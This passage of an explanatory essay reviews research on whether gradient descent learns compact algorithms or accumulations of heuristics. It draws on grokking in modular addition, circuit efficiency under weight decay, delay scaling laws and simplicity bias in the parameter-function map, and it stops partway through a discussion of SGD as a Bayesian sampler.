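# Does gradient descent favour compact general algorithms or accumulations of shallow heuristics?

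## What is the disagreement about?

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets from examples. Some trained networks solve a task with a compact algorithm, a single short procedure that gives the right answer on all or nearly all inputs. Others rely on heuristics, partial rules that are each right on some inputs, or only a little more often than chance, and that together cover most cases. Researchers disagree about which outcome gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to produce, and under what conditions. No accepted theory settles the matter. Even the optimistic *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) claims only that such a theory is emerging.

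### Training, loss and circuits

Gradient descent needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. It starts from random weights, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the weights a small distance the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step. Either way, a step depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, and nothing in the procedure compares whole solutions with one another. Training loss is the loss on the examples that drive these steps. Test loss is the loss on examples held back. A network that has only stored the answers to its training examples (memorisation) has a low training loss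 and a high test loss.

When a task has a fixed set of possible answers, the network produces one number, called a logit, for each answer. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the logits into probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for such tasks, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, averaged over examples. It is $\ln 113$, about 4.7, when the network spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers, and approaches zero as the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct answer.

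It never quite gets to zero, though. Once a network answers every training example correctly, gradient descent can still lower the loss by scaling up the logits, which typically requires larger weights. Weight decay pulls the other way by steadily shrinking all of them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the combined objective as

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{cross-entropy}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

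Here $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is a part of the network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation from input to output. One network can hold several circuits for the same task, all contributing to the same logits.

### Addition modulo 113

Much of the evidence comes from a very small task. The network must add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a small network of the type used in today's language models) on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication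 that 51 comes after 50.

The obvious way to fit the training data is a lookup table that stores about 3,830 answers, one for each training pair. Such a table contains no answers for the other 8,940 or so pairs.

The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart had ended up with something else. Picture a dial with 113 marks. Each number is a position on the dial, that is, an angle; adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the wrap-around at 113 comes for free. The network does this at several frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, which amount to dials that turn $k$ times as fast. Its input layer converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of two angles, $\phi = w_k a$ and $\psi = w_k b$. Its middle layers combine these by the school identities

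$$\cos(\phi+\psi) = \cos\phi\,\cos\psi - \sin\phi\,\sin\psi$$

$$\sin(\phi+\psi) = \sin\phi\,\cos\psi + \cos\phi\,\sin\psi$$

which give the cosine and sine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$. Its output layer then computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate answer $c$. That cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the correct sum and less than 1 otherwise. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

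One frequency would in principle be enough to identify the right answer, but only by a very small margin. For 50 + 80 the right answer is 17, and at frequency 14 the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 against 17's score of 1. Summed over all five frequencies with equal weights, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4, because the cosines all equal 1 at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues tested the pattern they found in the weights by removing parts of the network's computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the remainder had been slight noise. Removing the ten directions in the middle layer's activity that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly. Few claims about the inside of a neural network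 have support this direct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on reverse-engineering networks, treats this line of work as the most complete demonstration of tracking a mechanism as it forms. However, as Nanda and colleagues point out, the network is tiny and the analysis took a great deal of manual effort.

### Grokking

The network memorises its training data before it learns the trigonometric algorithm. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data.

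Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named this pattern in *Grokking*. They trained small two-layer transformers, with about 400,000 weights, to fill in missing entries in operation tables. Their best-known run trained on half of the equations for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out equations barely moved until 100,000 steps and became near-perfect only at around a million. Generalisation took longer with less training data. On a harder table, the composition of permutations of five objects, training sets held around 25 to 30% of the equations, and removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%.

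Grokking is relevant to the dispute because the network's training loss is already tiny during the plateau. A lookup table fits the training pairs as well as the algorithm does, so a better fit to the data cannot explain much of the change, and something else about training must. Weight decay is the leading candidate, since Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok modular addition without it or some other form of regularisation (any device that holds back large or complicated solutions). It cannot be the only route to grokking, because Power and colleagues ran their million-step example without weight decay.

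Grokking also occurs well outside modular arithmetic. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that some researchers suspected it was peculiar to transformers until others found it in different deep networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, where there is no trigonometric circuit to learn. A late jump in test accuracy is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model has learned a compact algorithm. For modular addition, the stronger evidence comes from analysing the weights.

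### Program synthesis or low-hanging fruit

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) argues that gradient descent favours compact algorithms. Program synthesis means searching through possible programs for one that fits the data. Furman hypothesises that deep learning succeeds because it performs a workable version of this search, with a preference for simple programs built out of parts. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Furman suggests that gradient descent reaches similar solutions by entirely different means. His two main examples are modular addition and an image classifier in which researchers traced a car detector back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which are themselves built from simpler shapes that the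 network reuses for other objects.

The standard measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given function or string. For addition modulo 113, that program is one line of code, whereas a naive listing of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how a network computes the function. A network that had stored the complete table would compute the same function as the trigonometric network and so would have the same Kolmogorov complexity. In the discussion under the essay, Furman raises the related problem that Kolmogorov complexity refers to the shortest possible program, while gradient descent has access only to the implementation currently in the weights and its immediate surroundings. He therefore prefers to speak of simple programs rather than simple functions.

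In *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, Vaintrob and Panickssery (2023) describe SGD as a greedy search that repeatedly takes whichever improvement in loss is easiest to reach at the moment. They therefore expect it to tend to end with shallow circuits and heuristics working together, even where there is a simpler algorithm whose parts are not useful on their own. Enough easy improvements, each built on earlier ones, may still add up to quite deep computation, so they do not think this limits what networks can do.

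The positions are closer than their labels suggest, partly because Furman claims less than a quick reading of his essay might imply. He writes that the known cases show networks can learn solutions composed of parts, and that such solutions have appeared alongside generalisation. The cases don't show that this always happens, or that training has a consistent bias towards simplicity. He also grants that results as clean as the one for modular addition are very rare. Elsewhere in the discussion, he endorses a stronger claim, that the map from weights to functions is strongly biased towards simple functions, but warns that this is easy to phrase in a way that makes it true by definition.

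### Generalising without a single algorithm

When a network groks modular addition, it goes from memorising to generalising and, at the same time, from storing thousands of separate entries to using one procedure. These are different changes, though people often treat them as the same. Generalising means doing well on unseen inputs, however the network computes its answers, and a network that uses many heuristics instead of one algorithm can do very well on them.

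Vaintrob and Panickssery consider two rules that each sort images into ten classes. Each rule assigns full probability to the correct class on 90% of images and guesses at random on the other 10%, so its accuracy is 91%. If the two rules fail independently, adding their logits leaves only 1% of images to guesswork. Accuracy rises to about 99%, and cross-entropy falls tenfold, from roughly 0.23 to 0.023. Neither rule stores any training example, so evidence that a network has stopped memorising does not by itself show that it has found a compact algorithm.

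Training can miss a short description even when one exists, as Power and colleagues found when they trained networks on operation tables. One operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, is a single short formula, yet the networks only memorised it within the allotted 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table as training data. They did generalise on an operation that takes two rules and a switch between them: $x/y$ when $y$ is odd and $x-y$ when $y$ is even. There may also be no short description to find, since *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proves, for a formal notion of succinctness, that most programs have no succinct algorithm behind them.

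The distinction between a compact algorithm and an ensemble is a matter of degree, even for the modular-addition network, the standard example of a compact algorithm. Vaintrob and Panickssery trained their own version of the network and describe its frequencies as an ensemble of redundant circuits, each supplying part of the information about the answer. It still seems fair to call the algorithm compact, because the circuits all follow the same recipe, each with a different value of $k$, and the recipe covers every input.

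### Three meanings of "favours"

The word "favours" needs the same care, because researchers use it for at least three different things.

"Favour" can refer to volume, meaning that more weight settings implement one solution than another, so a random draw is more likely to hit the first. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines this volume as the probability that a chosen random distribution assigns to a neighbourhood of a trained network. The neighbourhood consists of weight settings that behave acceptably like the trained network (for instance, those with low loss on a dataset).

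"Favour" can refer to speed, meaning that gradient descent reaches one solution sooner. A solution can take up a relatively large volume of the possible weight settings and still be very slow for gradient descent to find. Furman's example is a pseudorandom function, one whose outputs look random although a short program generates them. A learner that considered all weight settings at once would find it fairly quickly, since a large enough network can have the generator written into its weights. Gradient descent cannot find it in any reasonable time, because if it could, it would break modern cryptography.

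Or it can refer to the penalised loss at the end of training, the sum of cross-entropy and weight penalty in the formula above. On modular addition, speed favours memorisation, which comes first, but the trigonometric algorithm has the lower penalised loss when there is enough training data. Varma and colleagues attribute this to its circuit producing equally large logits with a smaller parameter norm.

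"Favour" has different senses in the main arguments. Arguments from weight decay are about which solutions have lower penalised loss. Arguments from the number of weight settings that produce each function are about which solutions fill more of weight space. Vaintrob and Panickssery's argument is about how quickly circuits form and in what order. They can accept that simple solutions fill more of weight space, because their objection is that SGD does not choose solutions by sampling that space at random.

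## How can weight decay replace memorisation with an algorithm?

After a network has memorised its training data, the cross-entropy is close to zero, so training can reduce the loss further mainly by lowering the weight penalty. The network can lower this penalty by producing the same answers with a smaller parameter norm. Varma and colleagues use this to explain grokking. They call a circuit efficient if it needs little parameter norm to produce logits of a given size, and argue that weight decay shifts weight from inefficient circuits to efficient ones.

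### Three ingredients

The explanation requires that two kinds of circuit can fit the task's training data, one that generalises and one that only memorises. The generalising circuit must be more efficient. It must also be slower to learn, or the network would never go through a stage of pure memorisation.

To check that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues wrote a simulation that contains no neural network. Two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. Both give the right answers on the training examples, but on the test examples the generalising table is right and the memorising table is confidently wrong. Gradient descent only adjusts how strongly each table contributes to the logits. Each strength is a product of two numbers, $w = w_1 w_2$, which lets the experimenters control how fast it grows. The slope of the loss with respect to $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2$, so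 a small starting value of $w_2$ means slow growth. They started $w_2$ at 1 for the memorising table and at 0.005 for the generalising one.

The simulation reproduced the grokking curve. The memorising table dominated early in training. The generalising table did not grow noticeably until around step 2,500, after which it displaced the memorising table and the total norm fell. When Varma and colleagues made the generalising table need a larger weight norm than the memorising one to produce the same output, the test loss never came down. When they let both tables learn at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss, without a delay. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it is weak evidence about real networks because the experimenters built all three ingredients into it.

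### The cleanup phase

Better evidence on timing comes from the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. They knew which frequencies the trigonometric algorithm uses, so they could track it separately from the memorised answers. They measured the loss with only those frequencies left in the logits, and the training loss with those frequencies deleted. The algorithm formed during the plateau in test accuracy, while the memorised answers were still in place. In the last phase, which they call cleanup, weight decay removed the memorised answers and test accuracy jumped. Most of the algorithm had formed before the jump, so the jump is a poor guide to when the network learned it.

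Test accuracy stays low until cleanup because the memorising circuit also produces logits on inputs outside the training set. Those logits are wrong, and they outweigh the algorithm's logits until the memorising circuit has shrunk.

Varma and colleagues tracked the same process in a run they picked at random. By step 200 the network answered every training example correctly and its parameter norm was at its peak. Over the next 1,300 steps the norm fell, and the algorithm's contribution to the correct logit overtook memorisation's. The test loss only started to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. These measurements are rough because both circuits raise the correct logit on training examples, so the method counts some of memorisation's contribution as the algorithm's.

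### How the penalty divides weight between circuits

The formal part of the account, which the paper labels Theorem D.4, concerns a network that contains several circuits with identical logits on the training data. Let $P_i$ be the parameter norm that circuit $i$ needs to produce logits of a standard size, and $w_i$ the strength at which the network runs it. In a plain network with $\kappa$ layers, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. Running a circuit at strength $w_i$ therefore means scaling its weights by $w_i^{1/\kappa}$, and the objective becomes

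$$L(w) = L_{\text{cross-entropy}}\Big(\sum_i w_i C_i\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i w_i^{2/\kappa} P_i^2$$

where $C_i$ stands for the logits of circuit $i$ at standard size. The theorem gives the strengths that minimise this objective:

- If $\kappa \ge 2$, every circuit that costs more than the cheapest gets no weight at all.
- If $\kappa < 2$, every circuit keeps some weight, in proportion to $P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$.

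Since all the circuits give the same training logits, the cross-entropy depends only on their total strength, and how that total is divided affects only the penalty. At $\kappa = 2$ the penalty on a circuit is proportional to $w_i P_i^2$, so each unit of strength in a circuit adds the same amount, and the total penalty is lowest when all the strength is in the circuit with the smallest $P_i$. Above 2 the penalty per unit falls as a circuit grows, which favours concentration even more. Below 2 the first small amount of strength adds almost no penalty and each further unit adds more, so the penalty is lowest when every circuit has some strength. The best division is then the one where an extra unit of strength adds the same penalty in every circuit, which means that $w_i^{(2-\kappa)/\kappa}P_i^2$ is equal for all circuits. Solving for $w_i$ gives the formula.

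In the simulation, the generalising table had norm 1, the memorising table had norm 2, and $\kappa$ was 1.2. The exponent is then $-2.4/0.8 = -3$, so a circuit with twice the norm gets an eighth of the strength. This 8 to 1 split minimises the weight-decay penalty. For a total strength of 9, and leaving out the constant $\alpha/2$, the penalty is $8^{5/3} + 4 = 36$, compared with 38.9 if all the strength goes to the generalising table and 156 if it all goes to the memorising table. So in this setting weight decay shrinks memorisation to a ninth of the training logits but doesn't eliminate it.

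The proof assumes that the circuits produce identical training logits, so a unit of one can replace a unit of another without changing the cross-entropy. Partial heuristics can't be swapped this way. If one rule handles some of the training examples and a second rule handles others, moving strength from the second to the first raises the loss on the examples that only the second gets right. Both rules can therefore keep their weight even if one is much less efficient. The theorem compares complete solutions to the training data. A set of heuristics that together fit the data could be treated as a single circuit, but the theorem doesn't establish whether such a set has a larger norm than a single algorithm.

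### Why memorising gets more expensive with more data

The theorem takes the norms as given, so Varma and colleagues need a separate argument for why the generalising circuit should be more efficient. They compare a network trained on one dataset with another trained on the same dataset plus one example. The second network can't normally be more efficient than the first, because it would then have been the better solution for the smaller dataset too.

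If the first network already predicts the new example correctly, it doesn't need to change and its efficiency stays the same. If it gets the example wrong, it needs extra norm to correct the error. A memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong, so it needs more norm as the dataset grows, while a generalising circuit needs the same amount.

With only a handful of examples (Varma and colleagues suggest fewer than five), memorising the answers should require a smaller weight norm than building an algorithm. The norm needed for memorisation rises with the number of examples, while the norm needed for the algorithm stays flat. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two are equal the critical dataset size. They expect grokking well above this size and continued memorisation well below it, however long the network trains. If a task has few possible inputs, even training on all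 of them may not reach the critical size.

### Tests of the account

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions with one-layer transformers, mostly on addition modulo 113. They first measured how the norm needed for a given logit changes with dataset size, using networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They produced the memorising networks by training on random labels, which can only be memorised. To get generalising networks, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the trigonometric algorithm supplied more than 95% of the size of the logits. As the theory predicts, the norm needed rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed level in the generalising ones. But the random starting weights also made a large difference, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some of the generalising ones.

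The second prediction was that grokking should reverse if a network that has already grokked continues training on a dataset below the critical size. Memorisation then needs smaller weights than the algorithm, so weight decay should remove the algorithm. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, a result they call ungrokking. The only change to the training data was the removal of examples. This is the strongest evidence for the account, because few other explanations of grokking predict it.

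The third prediction was that the point of collapse should not depend on the strength of weight decay. The penalty strength $\alpha$ scales the penalty on both circuits equally, so it can't change which one has the smaller penalty, and it does not appear in the proportions of Theorem D.4. On modular addition, the curves for different decay strengths almost coincided. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, and for most of them the transition point again did not depend on decay strength.

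Near the critical size, weight decay penalises the two circuits about equally, so a network might settle on a mixture, though the theory doesn't require it. To look for such cases, Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks from random starting weights, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six ended in clear semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy; one of them stopped at 83%. Many others plateaued for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. Six is a small number, but the researchers had expected such cases to be hard to find, since the critical size varies with the random start and accuracy changes sharply around it.

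The mixtures don't quite fit the theorem. If $\kappa$ is the number of layers, a network with several layers should rely entirely on the most efficient circuit, but the observed sharing looks more like the case where $\kappa$ is below 2. Varma and colleagues present their simplified model as a check on the three ingredients, not as a quantitative prediction, and the theorem is best read the same way.

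A more serious complication is that the critical size depends on where training starts. Networks that had already grokked fell to about 70% test accuracy when the researchers cut their data to between 800 and 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed around 2,000 examples to reach the same accuracy. In the ungrokking runs, starting from the algorithm also led to a lower training loss than starting from random weights. Gradient descent from scratch was therefore missing better solutions at these dataset sizes, so the penalised loss alone doesn't determine the outcome. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept.

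### How long the replacement takes

Several preprints from 2026 measure the delay between memorising and generalising. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive it from the rate at which weights shrink. When the training loss is near zero its slope nearly vanishes, and each step does little except multiply the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is again the step size and $\lambda$ the decay strength. The norm then falls exponentially, and the delay is the time it takes to get from the memorising solution down to the generalising one:

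$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ is the network's weights when it has memorised, and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ is its weights after it has generalised. In their basic experiment, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97 from half of the pairs. The squared norm of the weights fell from about 3,900 to about 300. With their settings of $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, weight decay alone would take roughly 1,300 steps to shrink it that much, and the delay they measured averaged 1,000 steps.

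They then varied the decay strength, with ten runs at each value:

| Decay strength | Runs that generalised | Average step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

This sweep need not contradict the finding that decay strength makes no difference to the outcome. The ungrokking experiments measured where networks end up, whereas the sweep largely measured how fast they get there. Truong and colleagues report no grokking within 15,000 steps at strengths of 0.01 and below. But networks with a strength of 0.1 needed 12,700 steps, and the paper's own law implies that networks with a tenth of that decay would need roughly ten times as long. When the 0.01 runs stopped, the squared norm had dropped from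 about 14,700 to 11,900, so the shrinkage was under way. Those runs show that weak decay is slow, but not that it leads to a different endpoint.

The failures at the top of the range have a different cause. Truong and colleagues attribute them to decay so strong that the network can neither build up the large weights it needs to memorise nor maintain a solution with low loss. Varma and colleagues' argument doesn't apply there, because it is about which of two circuits incurs the smaller penalty, and a heavy enough penalty may outweigh the benefit of either.

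*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) tested 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division. Among the 297 runs that grokked, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to the decay strength to the power −0.64 and the training fraction to the power −2.04. Doubling the decay cut the time by a factor of about 1.6, and doubling the data cut it by a factor of about 4. The strong effect of data is compatible with Varma and colleagues' account, in which each added example increases the weight norm needed for memorisation, but they had no explanation for why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

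Kataria also conjectures that below a critical decay strength of about 1.0, memorisation is stable and the network does not generalise. The evidence is thin. At a strength of 0.1, a little under 60% of Kataria's own networks generalised, as did all ten of Truong and colleagues' networks. Kataria also stopped each run at 150,000 steps, so a similar boundary would appear if weaker decay only delayed generalisation.

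Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, likewise describe a narrow "Goldilocks" range of weight decay, with failure on either side. The range depends on the optimiser as well as the task. Their transformers used a decay of 1.0 with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and applies decay separately. Their plain feed-forward networks grokked with a decay of 0.0005 under SGD. In one comparison, networks of the same depth failed in all five runs with a decay of 0.002 and succeeded in all five with 0.0005. Manir and Rupa attribute the failures to the stronger decay, which they say prevented memorisation, but the two sets of runs also differed in step size and width, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of decay.

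All of these studies let the norm change freely, so they leave open whether its fall causes generalisation or merely accompanies it. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by rescaling the weights after every step to hold the total norm at a fixed multiple of the value at which an undisturbed network generalises. The networks generalised at every norm tested, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm. In a two-layer network, holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled that time. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, since they soon drifted back.

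This result counts against the idea that a network's weights have to shrink to some particular size before it can generalise. It fits more easily with circuit efficiency, because even when the total norm is fixed, moving weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one produces larger logits and a lower cross-entropy. But the experiment didn't track the circuits separately, so this remains an interpretation. The experiment also comes from the same research group as the delay law, so it isn't an independent check on that law. The effect changed when the researchers added layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers that rescales activity inside the network and so weakens the link between weight size and output size.

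### Is weight decay necessary?

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, and others have since found grokking without it, although grokking then tends to be slower and harder to produce.

Penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a small network on addition modulo 97 and replaced the usual penalty on squared weights. One substitute was the sum of the absolute values of the weights (the L1 norm), which favours solutions where many weights are zero. Another was the nuclear norm, which favours weight matrices that combine only a few underlying patterns. Both produced grokking, with a longer delay when the penalty was weaker. Under the L1 penalty,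 the network generalised even though the L2 norm of its parameters rose during training. Notsawo and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of penalties, the delay scales inversely with the product of step size and penalty strength, as in the norm-separation law.

Which penalty works depends on the solution. Notsawo and colleagues study the recovery of a list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from a limited set of measurements. With an L1 penalty, gradient descent finds the right list after a delay. With an L2 penalty, the test error also changes abruptly late in training, but the network still doesn't generalise. A penalty favours solutions that are small by its own measure, and these generalise only if that measure suits the task. Ordinary weight decay works on modular addition because the trigonometric algorithm happens to have a small L2 norm. A small norm is not the same as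 a short description, even if a theorem connects norm to program length.

Notsawo and colleagues also found that deeper versions of their linear networks recovered the right list without an explicit penalty, because gradient descent in such networks already tends to find solutions with many zeros.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, go further and argue that grokking needs no weight decay at all. Their model is simple enough to solve on paper. Each input has one informative feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a small number $\varepsilon$, along with many features of pure noise. The network computes

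$$f(x) = u\,v\,x_1 + w \cdot z$$

where $x_1$ is the informative feature, $z$ the list of noise features, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the weights. The noise features can match most of the training labels by coincidence, and the network learns to use them quickly. The informative feature predicts every label perfectly, but its weights grow at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the network comes to rely on it much later. The delay arises from the difference in speed alone.

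Weight decay can also do harm in this model. The contribution of the informative feature ends up at $1 - \lambda/(\varepsilon q)$, or at zero if that is negative, where $q$ is the share of training labels that the noise features don't account for. Gning and Dohmatob ran simulations with 400 examples and 360 noise features, which makes $q$ about 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula predicts that a decay of $\lambda = 0.001$ removes the informative feature completely. With that much decay, the simulated network never reached the target of 95% test accuracy, which it did reach without decay.

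However, Gning and Dohmatob's main results apply when there are fewer noise features than examples. The noise then can't fit the labels exactly, so some training loss remains after the network has classified most of the examples correctly, and this loss pushes the network towards the informative feature. Varma and colleagues consider the harder case where memorisation fits the training data completely. The closest equivalent in the toy model has more noise features than examples. Once the noise features fit every label, the training loss no longer pushes the network towards the informative feature. In Gning and Dohmatob's analysis, weight decay then shrinks that feature's contribution to zero, and test accuracy ends at chance. Their paper proves that late generalisation can happen without weight decay, but it doesn't identify what would drive it once memorisation is complete.

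Varma and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that gradient descent has a regularising effect of its own, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows down as decay gets weaker but doesn't disappear when decay reaches zero. They cite, among other results, a theorem by Lyu and Li showing that gradient descent maximises the margin in a large class of networks. The margin is the gap between the correct logit and the best wrong one, relative to the size of the weights, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. They present the idea as speculation and did not test it. They claim only that circuit efficiency is at least part of the explanation when weight decay is present. Others explain the delay as a late change from lazy to rich training, when the network's internal features start to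 change.

### No circuits in between

Varma and colleagues write that the account also relies on there being two clusters of circuits, one that is learned quickly but is inefficient and one that is learned slowly but is efficient, with nothing in between. This gap makes the transition sharp. They don't expect such a gap in realistic settings, where a model performs well by combining many circuits for different aspects of the task, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic in a language model. These circuits would vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Efficiency also becomes harder to define, because no single circuit fits all of the training data.

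Even in modular addition, there may be intermediate solutions between memorisation and the final algorithm. Varma and colleagues guess that their semi-grokking runs plateau because the network moves through a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient than the last and slower to learn.

Heuristics that hold on unseen inputs would fall into this gap, and the argument from dataset size applies much less strongly to them than to memorisation. A heuristic that already gives the right answer on a new example doesn't need to change, so only exceptions add to the weight penalty. Suppose a set of heuristics is right on 99% of inputs and the network memorises the rest. If storing an exception adds about as much to the penalty as storing any other answer, the total penalty grows about a hundred times more slowly with dataset size than it would for a pure lookup table. A single algorithm would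 then have the lower penalty only on a far larger dataset, which might need more examples than the task has inputs.

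## Why would a network prefer functions with short descriptions?

Circuit efficiency concerns parameter norm, but two other arguments connect weights to description length more directly. The first is that if most weight settings compute simple functions, training may end at a simple function because so many settings compute one. The second is that, for some kinds of network, the smallest weight norm that can compute a function grows with the length of the shortest program for it.

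### The volume argument

Every setting of a network's weights computes some function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the rule that takes weights to functions the parameter-function map. If the weights are random, the map gives each function $f$ a probability $P(f)$, the share of random draws that compute it. Many weight settings can compute the same function, so some functions may be far more probable than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the probabilities obey

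$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate exactly, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the upper bound on a function's probability is about one in a million at complexity 20 and about $10^{-30}$ at complexity 100.

The bound comes from a coding argument. If the network's layout and the distribution of its random weights both have short descriptions, a program could in principle work out the probability of every function and give the probable ones short codewords. Standard codes need about $\log_2(1/P)$ bits for an item of probability $P$, so a very probable function can't be complex. For example, a function that comes up once in a thousand draws of the weights has a description of about ten bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe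 the network.

The upper bound allows simple functions to be rare, and even a network that computed every function with equal probability would satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't prove that any map is biased, only what form a bias must take if there is one. Randomly drawn functions do tend to have probabilities close to the bound, but some simple functions can still be very rare.

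We therefore need experiments to tell whether real networks are biased, and Boolean functions are a convenient place to start. A Boolean function takes a few bits and returns one bit. With seven input bits there are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones, giving the output for each input in order, specifies the function. "Always answer 0" is a string of 128 zeros. "Copy the first bit" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. There are $2^{128}$ possible strings, about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and most have no pattern.

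Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion random weight settings for a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, which can express almost all of these functions. If every function were equally likely, ten billion samples would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Instead, the frequencies closely fitted a curve on which the $r$-th most common function has a probability of about $1/(89r)$, so the most common one made up roughly 1% of samples. The high-probability functions all had low complexity, measured by how well Lempel–Ziv compression can shorten a function's list of outputs. The size of the smallest Boolean expression for a function also correlated with its probability.

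They found a similar result with images. They estimated how likely random weights are to reproduce the labels of 10,000 training images, and the probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the labels with random ones. Labels that a network can only memorise take up a much smaller share of weight space than labels that follow a pattern.

### Does gradient descent follow the volume?

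The volume argument also requires gradient descent to choose among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to $P(f)$, because training does not draw weights at random. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions under which it would. The noise from using small random batches would have to be equally strong in every direction, stay the same throughout weight space, and have one particular overall strength, and nothing guarantees this in practice.

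In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the claim directly. Their benchmark was the Bayesian posterior, which is how often each function occurs among random draws of the weights that get every training example right. Sampling enough draws would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

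In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The researchers identified each trained network's function by its answers on 100 test images, so there were about $10^{30}$ possible functions. They trained the network a million times with SGD and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

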